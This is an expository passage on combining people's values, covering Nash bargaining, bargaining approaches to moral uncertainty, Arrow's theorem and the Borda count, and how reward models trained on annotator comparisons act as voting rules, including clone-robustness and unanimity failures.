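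## The view that values combine through bargaining

Bargaining theory starts from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the bargainers fail to agree. In the paperclip and staple case, this was the 30 per cent chance that each agent had by fighting. A person's gain from an option is her utility for it minus her utility at the disagreement point. The best-known rule chooses the option with the largest Nash product, which is everyone's gains multiplied together.

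If a lottery yields paperclips with probability p and staples otherwise, the two gains are p − 0.3 and 0.7 − p. Their product is largest when p is 0.5, so the rule picks the fair lottery, which can't score higher than both outcomes under any weighted sum.

Now suppose that Ana and Ben lose their shared budget if they fail to agree, and that Ana considers this as bad as plan Z and Ben considers it as bad as plan X. The disagreement point is then 0 for both. The products are 10 × 0 = 0 for X, 5 × 4 = 20 for Y and 0 × 7 = 0 for Z, so Y wins. If we double Ben's numbers, the products become 0, 40 and 0, and Y still wins. The same doubling moved the highest sum from X to Z.

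This holds for any change to Ben's utilities that preserves his preferences. If each utility u becomes au + b, his utility at the disagreement point changes in the same way. The b cancels when we subtract, so each of his gains is multiplied by a, and so is each product. The disagreement point thus provides the true zero that a geometric mean of utilities otherwise lacks.

### Nash's conditions

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, offered a new treatment in 1950 of an old question in economics, which arises whenever one buyer faces one seller. He considered two people who can also agree on lotteries, and proved that only one rule meets four conditions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list them roughly as follows:

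- Replacing anyone's utilities with another version of the same scale doesn't change the outcome.
- No available option is better than the outcome for one person and at least as good for the other.
- If the two people's positions are exactly alike, they end up with equal utility.
- Removing an option that would not have won doesn't change the winner.

We can use Ana and Ben's numbers to see why these conditions lead to the product. The first condition lets us divide Ana's numbers by 5 and Ben's by 4, which turns X into (2, 0), Y into (1, 1) and Z into (0, 1.75). No plan or lottery then gives them a total above 2. We can compare this with a larger problem that includes every pair of non-negative utilities with a total of 2 or less. Ana's and Ben's positions in the larger problem are identical, so they must get equal utility, and (1, 1) is the only equal pair with no alternative that is better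 for both. We return to the real problem by removing only losing pairs, so (1, 1), which is plan Y, must still win.

The same steps work for any two-person problem. We can always rescale so that the option with the highest product becomes (1, 1). No available pair can then total more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair into (1, 1) would raise the product.

The fourth condition is the most disputed, because it ignores what people could have hoped for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions leads to a different unique solution, in which each person gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. For Ana and Ben this means a lottery with a 14/15 chance of Y and a 1/15 chance of X, which gives each of them about 53 per cent of that gain. If X then becomes unavailable, Nash's solution stays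 the same, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's moves to a lottery between Y and Z, because Ana can now get at most 5. Her expected utility falls from 5.3 to 3.5.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) also reached a solution a second way, by modelling the negotiation itself as a game in which each player acts alone. Such a model is naturally read as a forecast of what self-interested people will agree to. The four conditions can be read either as a forecast or as standards for a fair arbitrator, and much of the dispute over the Nash product is about which of the two it is meant to provide.

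*The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) extended Nash's bargaining solution from two bargainers to a whole society. A society has no outcome to fall back on if negotiations fail, so the paper assumed an "origin", a state that is among the worst for everyone, and measured each person's gains from there.

### Between the sum and the worst-off

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising

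log(gain₁) + log(gain₂) + … + log(gainₙ).

Doubling anyone's gain therefore counts the same, whether the gain goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. Rescaling one person's utilities adds the same constant to every option's total, so it can't affect the ranking.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, place the product in a family of rules that differ in how strongly they favour people with small gains. For a number α of zero or more, other than 1, we can write the family as

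W = Σ gainᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

with the sum of logarithms filling the gap at α = 1. At α = 0 this is the plain sum. As α grows without limit, it approaches the maximin rule, which picks the option whose smallest gain is largest. Three options for two people show the difference.

| | First person's gain | Second person's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
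| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

The sum picks A, the product B and maximin C. If we multiply the second person's numbers by four, the sum picks C and maximin picks B, while the product still picks B. Within this family, only the product always gives the same choice when each person's numbers are rescaled separately, so someone who rejects comparisons between people can't choose α to suit his taste for equality.

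Using the product fixes how much priority people with small gains receive, and that priority can be extreme. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected that a minute change for somebody with very low welfare might outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, raising one person's gain from 0.001 to 0.002 makes up for cutting another's from 100 to 50. If someone gains nothing from any option, every product is zero, and the rule cannot rank the options by how they affect everyone else.

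Another argument for the product has attracted interest in online discussions of rationality and AI, where the product is called geometric averaging. It again starts from a chooser who doesn't know which member of society he will be. To maximise his average utility, he needs a probability of being each person and a scale for each person's utilities. To apply maximin, he needs a scale and a zero point for each person. Defenders of geometric averaging think that we have some idea of the probabilities and the zero points, but almost none of the scales. Once the probabilities and zero points are fixed, there is always a choice of scales on which the same option maximises both the average and the minimum, and it is the option with the highest product (each gain raised to the power of its probability). If we divide Ana's numbers by 5 and Ben's by 4, for example, Y ties with X for the highest sum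 and has the highest minimum.

This elegant result makes the product look less like an arbitrary compromise between two more principled rules. But the agreement between the two rules is not independent evidence that the scales measure anything, because we find those scales by first working out which option has the highest product and then setting everyone's gain from it to 1.

### Moral theories as bargainers

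A person torn between moral theories can imagine that each theory has a representative and ask what the representatives would agree on. The most popular rival approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory assigns every option a number for how strongly it favours that option, and the person weights these numbers by her credence (degree of belief) in each theory and adds them up. This requires a common unit for, say, utilitarianism and a theory of rights.

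Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore the Nash product as a replacement. With credences p₁, …, pₙ and a disagreement point d, the chooser picks the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ.

Rescaling one theory's numbers has no effect in bargaining, so the theories need no common unit. It also doesn't matter how finely we divide the theories. Two identical copies of a theory with credences of 0.2 and 0.3 have the same influence as one copy with 0.5. If we instead follow whichever theory we believe most, splitting a theory in two can change the result.

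The Nash product also limits the influence of theories on which the stakes are astronomical. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is nearly certain that she should pay for malaria nets, but has a tiny credence in a religion on which another charity saves souls from damnation. If the value of a soul is high enough, that charity has the higher expected choiceworthiness. But multiplying the religion's numbers by a billion does not change which option has the highest Nash product.

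Even so, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very little credence can still determine the choice if the disagreement point is bad enough according to the other theory. Suppose a chooser has 99 per cent credence in a theory that values the disagreement point at 0, option A at 1,001 and option B at 1,000. The other theory, with 1 per cent, values them at 0, 1 and 2. Moving from A to B reduces the first theory's gain by about a thousandth and doubles the second's, so B has the higher product.

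Many donors want to divide their money between causes when they are unsure which matters more. If value rises in proportion to spending, maximising expected choiceworthiness almost always means giving everything to one cause. Maximising the bargaining product can instead support a split. With 60 per cent credence in a theory that cares only about poverty and 40 per cent in one that cares only about animals, and with disagreement worth nothing to either, the best division is 60 to 40. But tossing a weighted coin that gives poverty a 60 per cent chance of receiving all the money, and animals a 40 per cent chance, has exactly the same product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the bargaining approach because they doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the coin. If donors split their money because they want a safe middle course, the product doesn't reflect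 that preference.

It is also unclear what the disagreement point should be, since there is no actual negotiation between moral theories that could break down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three options: a lottery to pick the theory that determines the choice, with each theory's chance equal to the credence in it; the result of doing nothing; and the lowest value that each theory assigns to any available option. They test the third with an example in which a grant-maker has four applications and divides his credence between two forms of utilitarianism.

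| | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, but including them changes which option wins. Without them, the two theories' lowest values are 10 and 0, and with equal credences the disease project has the highest product, 5 × 9 = 45. With them, the first theory's lowest value falls to −50, and cash wins with 60 × 10 = 600 against the disease project's 65 × 9 = 585. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the disagreement point should ignore any option that another option beats on every theory.

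Kaczmarek and colleagues instead base their disagreement point on a market. In their model, each theory owns a share of the chooser's resources equal to her credence in it, and spends that share as it likes if there is no deal. A donor torn between deworming and local soup kitchens splits her money, because neither theory has anything to offer the other.

Deals become possible when the theories would otherwise undo each other's work. In another of their cases, one theory favors more births and would fund fertility treatment, the other favors fewer and would fund contraception, and both assign some value to malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares of the budget spent on fertility, contraception and malaria, the result is worth 10f − 10c + 3m under the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m under the second. If the theories spend separately, f = c = 0.5 and the result is worth 0 under both. Putting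 everything into nets gives each a gain of 3, and no other division gives a higher product of the two gains.

When a choice cannot be divided, each theory gets a lottery ticket instead of money. A chooser with 10 per cent credence that she should push one man in front of a trolley to save two strangers would then have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also offer a version in which the chooser takes the option most likely to win the lottery.

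### One bargain or several

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection concerns Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which gives far more weight to the donation, and common-sense morality, which gives far more weight to the killing. The values of the four combinations under each theory are as follows, with the utilitarian number first.

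| | Kill one | Let two die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give to reducing extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over both choices together, each gives way on the choice it cares less about. With a disagreement point of −10 for both, letting two die and funding extinction risk gives a product of their gains of 19 × 19 = 361, and no other combination scores above 1. If they bargain over one choice at a time, they directly conflict on each and have nothing to trade, so a fair coin toss maximizes the product for each choice. Two coin tosses give each theory an expected value of 0 instead of 9.

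A sum doesn't have this problem when the two issues are separable, because the best combination is then the best choice on each. With the product, somebody has to decide which choices belong in the same bargain. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the options be the plans the chooser can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both matters at once, so she should. This is a sensible answer for Jenny, but it means two people with the same values can get different advice because one can plan further ahead.

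In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one way of maximising expected choiceworthiness, one that first rescales the theories to a common size. In the published version, they found bargaining neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

### What people call the best compromise

Moore and colleagues tested whether people's idea of a good compromise is closer to the sum or to the product. They treat the product as a simple model of contractualism, the view that morality rests on what people could agree to. They asked American adults to advise a local health department by picking the "best compromise" among three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Each proposal cut the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the travel time, or added years of life, and the size of the benefit differed between groups.

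The proposal with the highest sum of benefits usually also has the highest product, so the researchers looked for scenarios where it doesn't. In one set, where every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, they found 162 among 19,657 scenarios. In another set, with benefits anywhere from 1 to 101, about 17 per cent of scenarios qualified. In one scenario, one proposal saved two groups $101 a visit and the third $1, while another saved every group $51. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201.

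There were four conditions with 102 participants each. Some people saw a bar chart in which area represented the sum, some saw a three-dimensional chart in which volume represented the product, some saw both and some saw only the text. The results for the first set were:

| Visual aid | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the remaining option | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
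| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

The preference for the product was large, and no weaker among people who saw the chart designed around the sum. Without charts, only 42 per cent chose the option that was best under both rules, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so many of those participants probably struggled with the numbers. The second set of scenarios showed the same trend. Participants also preferred the product to maximin when the two rules led to different options.

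The language models mostly chose the product's option too. Where the two rules gave different answers, GPT-4 chose the product's option 83 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, and never chose the sum's. Claude 3 was similar, while davinci-002, an older model, performed at about chance level. But where the rules gave the same answer, GPT-4 chose the option that was best under both only 40 to 65 per cent of the time in the first set, so it wasn't reliably applying either rule, even though it could work out both when asked. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

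The experiment is good evidence that adding up benefits is not the neutral, common-sense default that many researchers take it for. It is much weaker evidence for the product in particular. When every benefit is 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product can strictly disagree only about whether 101, 101 and 1 is better than 51 for everyone. Anyone who dislikes leaving a group with almost nothing will choose 51 for everyone. So will a utilitarian who thinks that the first $50 does a group more than twice as much good as the next $50. Moore and colleagues also tried a sum with a penalty for inequality, and for two moderate sizes of penalty it never disagreed with the product in their scenarios.

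The participants also saw benefits in dollars, days and years, which are the same for every group. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether people value the product's main theoretical advantage, which is that it works without a common unit. It also didn't test the choice of zero. If every group in the example had received a further $100 under both proposals, and we still multiplied the full benefits, the product would be higher for the unequal proposal, at 4,080,501 compared with 3,442,951. Probably few participants would have changed their minds because of the extra $100.

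The fact that people call something a good compromise also doesn't show that a system should choose it. If many people share the intuition behind a rule, designers have a reason to expect that people will accept its decisions, but those who share the intuition may not have noticed what else the rule implies.

### Threats and independence

Choosing the plan with the highest product lets people benefit from being able to hurt each other. Suppose Ana can make a failure to agree worse for both of them, so that the disagreement point becomes −1 for her and −10 for Ben. The products are then 11 × 10 = 110 for X, 6 × 14 = 84 for Y and 1 × 17 = 17 for Z, so Ana gets her favourite plan, X, without having to carry out the threat. A negotiation between Ana and Ben may well end this way, but an AI system that used this rule to serve them both would reward whoever can do the most damage.

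Moral theories can't make threats, but Kaczmarek and colleagues' market has a similar weakness. A theory has a stronger bargaining position if its share would otherwise be spent on something terrible by another theory's standards, because failing to agree is then worse for that other theory.

The obvious remedy is to fix a disagreement point that nobody can manipulate, such as an equal division of resources. But choosing that point requires a judgement about what each person is entitled to before the bargaining starts, and that judgement can decide the outcome just as the weights in a sum can. With the product, we don't have to decide how much Ana's gains matter compared with Ben's, but we still have to choose the point from which their gains are measured.

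The remaining objection is that the product violates the independence axiom, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either of them. The product respects unanimity but isn't a weighted sum, so by Harsanyi's theorem it must violate one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, in this case independence. With one kidney and two patients, giving it directly to either patient has a product of 1 × 0 = 0, while a fair draw has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The product therefore ranks the draw higher, as Diamond does.

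Defenders of geometric averaging accept this and offer an everyday case. A couple have to move house. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston, and his preference is the stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then he learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a wonderful job in California, which they would both accept. Because he already does so well out of the plan, they agree that if the job falls through they will go to Atlanta. With a disagreement point of 0, these numbers fit the story:

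| | Her utility | His utility | Product on its own | Product as the fallback to California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 × 8.2 = 9.84 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 × 8.6 = 8.6 |
| California | 1 | 10 | | |

Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their order, which violates independence. The usual worry is that somebody could exploit the couple. Once the job has fallen through, they might pay to switch from Atlanta to Boston, even though they had just chosen the option with Atlanta. Defenders reply that the couple won't pay, because they will keep to the plan they thought fair at the start.

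That reply works, but it requires the couple to keep giving weight to a job that he didn't get. He might reasonably ask why he should live in Atlanta in return for a benefit that never arrived. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat the breach of independence as an objection in itself, since any rule that truly differs from maximising an expected sum has to break some axiom of expected utility theory.

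## The view that only rankings can be combined

Sums and Nash products both need utilities. To find Ana's, someone has to ask her which lottery between X and Z she would swap for Y. Few people face such a question, and their answers may break von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Her ranking of the three plans is much easier to find, because she reveals it whenever she picks one plan over another. Ordinalists hold that rankings are the only part of people's values that a collective choice can safely use.

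As a further reason, Arrow wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Ana's and Ben's preferences have no common unit, so even if we could measure how strong each preference is, a rule for combining them couldn't use that information.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

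The obvious way to combine rankings is to take a majority vote on each pair of options. Suppose three annotators rank three answers that a language model gave to the same prompt:

- Annotator 1: A, then B, then C
- Annotator 2: B, then C, then A
- Annotator 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the three annotators prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever answer wins, two of the three annotators would have preferred the same other answer. Condorcet described this in 1785, and such cycles are now called Condorcet cycles.

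Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. He set five conditions:

- The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result must always be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- The rule must respect unanimity.
- The order of any two options in the result must depend only on how people rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.
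- Nobody may be a dictator, meaning someone whose every strict preference becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are at least three options. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except the ban on cycles.

The general proof takes some work, but there is a short argument for three people if we also assume that the rule treats all people alike and all options alike. In the cycle above, two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the rule must treat these three contests the same. If the majority wins all three, the result is a cycle, and if the minority wins all three, the result is the reverse cycle. So all three must be ties, and by independence every two-to-one contest is a tie, however people rank the other options. Now change the rankings to A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. A against B and B against C are both two to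 one, so both are ties. A must then tie with C, even though all three people prefer A to C.

Weakening some of the conditions gains little. We could require the group's strict preferences to be transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, without requiring the same of ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, under Arrow's other conditions, a set of members would then jointly decide everything and each hold a veto.

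Whether majority voting produces a cycle depends on which rankings people really have. Suppose a third person joins Ana and Ben, and her favourite plan is Y. Y then beats X with her vote and Ben's, and beats Z with her vote and Ana's. There is no cycle because the plans lie on a line from X to Z and everyone likes plans less the further they are from her own favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always yields a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite on top. Otherwise, how common cycles are depends heavily on how varied people's rankings are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cycles are likely in large groups if every combination of rankings is equally probable, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Answers from a language model differ in accuracy, tone,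 length and political slant, so there is less reason to expect them to lie on one line than there is for tax rates.

### What the other options reveal

Most practical voting rules give up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count, for example, scores an option by how many times a voter prefers it to another option. It ranks options by score, so it can never produce a cycle. But suppose one voter ranks four candidates A-B-C-D and two others rank them B-A-C-D. B wins 8 comparisons and A wins 7, so B comes first. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B wins 6 and A comes first, even though no voter has changed how she ranks A against B.

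This gives the first voter a reason to lie. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people. Arrow defended independence on the grounds that people's preferences among unavailable options cannot be observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this defence is weaker than it sounds, because the condition also excludes preferences about available options. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were as observable as their opinions of George W. Bush and Al Gore, but independence forbids using them to rank Bush against Gore.

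Such information can change the result for Ana and Ben. Their rankings are X-Y-Z and Z-Y-X, so the Borda count gives every plan 2 points. These rankings omit the fact that both of them prefer Y to a lottery with a 45 per cent chance of X and a 55 per cent chance of Z. If that lottery is added to the ballot as a fourth option, both rank it third. Y then wins with 4 points, while X and Z get 3 each and the lottery gets 2.

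An option that nobody would choose has broken the tie, arguably in the right direction. If the ballot listed many evenly spaced lotteries between X and Z, the Borda count would come close to adding up Ana's and Ben's utilities after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. The number of options a person ranks between two others would then roughly measure how strongly they prefer one to the other. But whoever writes the ballot controls this measure. If the added lottery had a 60 per cent chance of X, Ana would prefer it to Y, and all four options would tie on 3 points.

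### A reward model as a voting rule

This eighteenth-century dispute also arises in training language models with reward models. When annotators disagree, fitting one reward model to their choices is in effect an election, and under ideal conditions the voting rule is the Borda count.

The derivation is short. Take one prompt and a fixed set of answers, and let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Suppose that they compare every pair equally often and that each answer may have any score at all. Training then looks for the scores r that make the annotators' choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, which means minimising

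L(r) = −Σ P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers.

Consider what happens when only y's score changes. The two terms for y and some other answer z contribute a slope of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z),

which is the share that the model predicts for y against z minus the actual share. At the minimum the slopes for all the other answers add up to zero, so

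Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)),

with both sums over every z other than y. The left side is y's Borda count, written in shares.

Next, we add one half to both sides, as if y had also faced itself. The right side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, including y. The function f is the same for every answer and increases with t. Therefore, as long as the minimum lies at finite scores, one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

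Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for language models in 2024. The fit gets each answer's total number of wins right, but it may get individual contests quite wrong.

Suppose that 20 annotators judge answers A, B and C. Seven rank them A-B-C, five rank them A-C-B, and eight rank them B-C-A. Twelve annotators rank A first, and A beats each of the others by 12 to 8. A wins 24 comparisons in all, against 23 for B and 13 for C. If we set C's score at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.77 for A and 0.70 for B. The model predicts that 52 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, but 60 per cent actually do.

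B does so well because only the five people who put it last rank it low, whereas eight people put A last. The Borda count thus rewards broad acceptability. That may be a virtue in an assistant that has to serve everyone, but critics object that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the annotators' choices on each pair to a single majority label. This looks like data cleaning, but it changes the voting rule. A reward model fitted to those labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is Arthur Copeland's rule rather than the Borda count. Under Copeland's rule, the size of each majority no longer matters, and A beats B by two contests to one.

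### Near-duplicate answers

Since the Borda count depends on which other options are on the ballot, a reward model's scores depend on which answers were in the comparison set. Developers usually sample those answers from a language model, which often produces the same answer several times in slightly different words.

Suppose the sample for the 20 annotators also contains a paraphrase of C. The annotators split evenly between C and the paraphrase and treat the two alike in every other comparison.

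| Answer | Wins without the paraphrase | Score | Wins with the paraphrase | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 24 | 0.77 | 36 | 0.68 |
| B | 23 | 0.70 | 38 | 0.78 |
| C | 13 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Paraphrase of C | | | 23 | 0 |

B now has the highest score. B beats C by 15 to 5, while A beats C by only 12 to 8, so each added copy of C raises B's score more than A's. Nobody's opinion has changed, and the majority still prefers A to B.

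The gap in the scores is small, but later training can enlarge it. In the standard method, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β at 20, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4 without the paraphrase, but multiplies the odds of B against A by about 8 when the paraphrase is included.

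Procaccia and colleagues, in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), define a test for whether a method avoids this. For any tolerance δ, however small, there must be a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one shifts no existing score by more than δ and gives the two near-copies scores within δ of each other. They prove that the standard fit fails this test. Their remedy is to weight each answer by the probability that it is the nearest one in the sample to a point picked at random from the space of possible answers. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights.

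If A, B and C each start with a third of the weight, C and its paraphrase end up with a sixth each. Together they count as much as C did alone, so the scores return to 0.77, 0.70 and 0. The method works if people's preferences change smoothly as answers change. It also needs a measure of how far apart two answers are, and choosing that measure requires judgement. For example, two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" have almost the same wording but mean opposite things to a patient.

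### When a reward model overrides everyone

The Borda result assumed that each answer could have any score. Real reward models have to score answers that no annotator has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the text. The simplest kind, a linear model, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward model trained in the standard way can violate unanimity, ranking answer A below answer B even though every annotator prefers A.

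*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives the original counterexample, which has two kinds of annotator and six answers. A smaller, similar case has four answers and two features, length and accuracy, both measured relative to answer R. Two annotators like length but care three times as much about accuracy. A third cares only that answers are short. The table gives the scores from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their comparisons.

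| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

S is a little shorter and a little more accurate than R, so all three annotators prefer it. But the fitted weights are about 0.32 for length and 0.22 for accuracy, which puts S below R.

The linear model fails to put S above R because the other comparisons affect the loss much more. P and Q are far from R and S, and the annotators disagree two to one about every pair except S and R, so the total loss depends heavily on how well the model fits those large, disputed differences. S and R are almost the same, so their scores are nearly equal whatever the weights, and ranking them correctly barely lowers the loss. Putting S above R would require a weight on accuracy more than twice the weight on length, which would worsen the fit to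 the other comparisons. If each answer had its own free score, training could have raised S's score alone. In a linear model, S's score can rise only if the weights change, and the scores of P and Q depend on the same weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement between annotators keeps the weights from growing very large, and comparisons that are common, or between very different answers, have the most influence on how the fit distributes the limited weight.

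Even a gap of 0.004 matters, because a linear model applies the same weights everywhere. Whenever one new answer is shorter than another by 2 and more accurate by 1, all three annotators prefer it, but the model scores it 0.41 lower.

The result matters more when developers train a model on a short list of written principles, treating each as a voter, than when they use large numbers of annotators, who rarely all agree. An answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then get the higher reward. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that unanimity can still fail when the reward model is somewhat more flexible, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of its weights. These are worst cases, built to make the fit fail, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in the much larger networks that companies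 train.

### Building other rules into training

Changing the data can restore unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons point in all directions of the feature space equally often and the compared answers are always the same distance apart. Real data are very different, though developers could get closer to this by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Even then, the fitted scores can contradict a majority ranking that contains no cycles.

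Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the data unchanged and study how much linear scores must be corrected to meet the conditions. They allow each answer a correction, called slack, on top of its linear score, and look for the smallest total slack that puts every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order by a set margin. (If the majorities form cycles, they drop enough majority pairs to break them.) Suppose three answers lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, that order and its reverse. Putting the middle answer first requires slack. If the feature's weight is 1, raising the middle answer's score by slightly more than 1 is enough, and a smaller weight requires a smaller correction.

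For the three annotators who judged P, Q, R and S, no slack is needed if the margin is small enough. Weights of one third on length and 1 on accuracy would order all six pairs as the majority does, so a linear model could have matched the majority, but standard training produced different weights. In other cases no weights can match the majority on every pair, and the slack measures how far short the features fall.

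Slack doesn't help with an answer that wasn't in the training set, so Nasipuri and colleagues also give a version that penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. On a dataset of people's judgements in deliberation, this version broke the unanimity and majority conditions 16 per cent less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, a modest improvement.

Another approach is to change the loss function, which measures how badly the scores fit the choices. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces loss functions that imitate Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison keeps growing as the scores get it more wrong, while the Kemeny version levels off at 1, so in the limit it just counts mistakes. For the 20 annotators, both Copeland's rule and Kemeny's put A first,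 with or without the paraphrase of C.

An and colleagues tested their loss functions on artificial preferences over five to nine options. The functions came much closer to the intended voting rules than the Bradley–Terry loss did. But each option's score could be adjusted independently, so the tests don't show how the functions behave when a network has to calculate scores from features. The work does show that developers can choose a voting rule by choosing a loss function, though any rule they choose will still break at least one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

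Richer features can't remove all of these problems, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In the three-annotator cycle, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a share of two thirds only when the score gap is log 2, or about 0.69. A would therefore have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. No scores can satisfy all three conditions, because the gaps around the cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 2.08.

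A model with crude features might not distinguish A from C, so it would give them the same score and predict an even split. Its error would look like a lack of detail. With finer features, the model can distinguish all three answers, but the preferences among them form a cycle that no scores can fit. Dong and colleagues prove that the total error divides exactly into these two parts, one from distinctions the features miss and one from preferences that no single score can express. As the features become richer, the first part shrinks and a lower bound on the second rises.

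They also report that the total error was often lowest for features of intermediate richness, on artificial data and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi. But if richer features include everything in the cruder ones, a model that uses them can reproduce any scores the cruder model could give, so its best possible fit to the same data cannot be worse. Where the error rose with richer features, the cause was probably the way the scores were fitted. The conclusion that is better supported is that once the features are good enough, the remaining error comes from disagreement, which a larger network won't remove.

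### Keeping the pairwise preferences

If a single score is the problem, a system could work directly from the shares P(y, z) instead. One way is to use a maximal lottery, an idea that the mathematician Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. A lottery chooses among the answers at random, giving each a set probability. Write M(y, z) = P(y, z) − P(z, y) for the majority margin of y over z. A lottery is maximal if the expected margin of an answer drawn from it over an answer drawn from any other lottery is never negative.

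In the three-annotator cycle, A leads B by a third, B leads C by a third, and C leads A by a third. Suppose the lottery gives the answers probabilities a, b and c. Three comparisons settle what they must be:

- Against a rival that always gives A, the expected margin is (c − b)/3, so c must be at least b.
- Against a rival that always gives B, it is (a − c)/3, so a must be at least c.
- Against a rival that always gives C, it is (b − a)/3, so b must be at least a.

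All three can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each answer gets one third. Rock, paper, scissors has the same solution for the same reason. A reward model fitted to these annotators would also give the answers equal scores, but the language model's existing tendencies would then determine which answer it gave.

If one answer beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. For the 20 annotators that answer is A, and adding any number of exact copies of C doesn't change the result. But Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies, even very close ones, can change the lottery.

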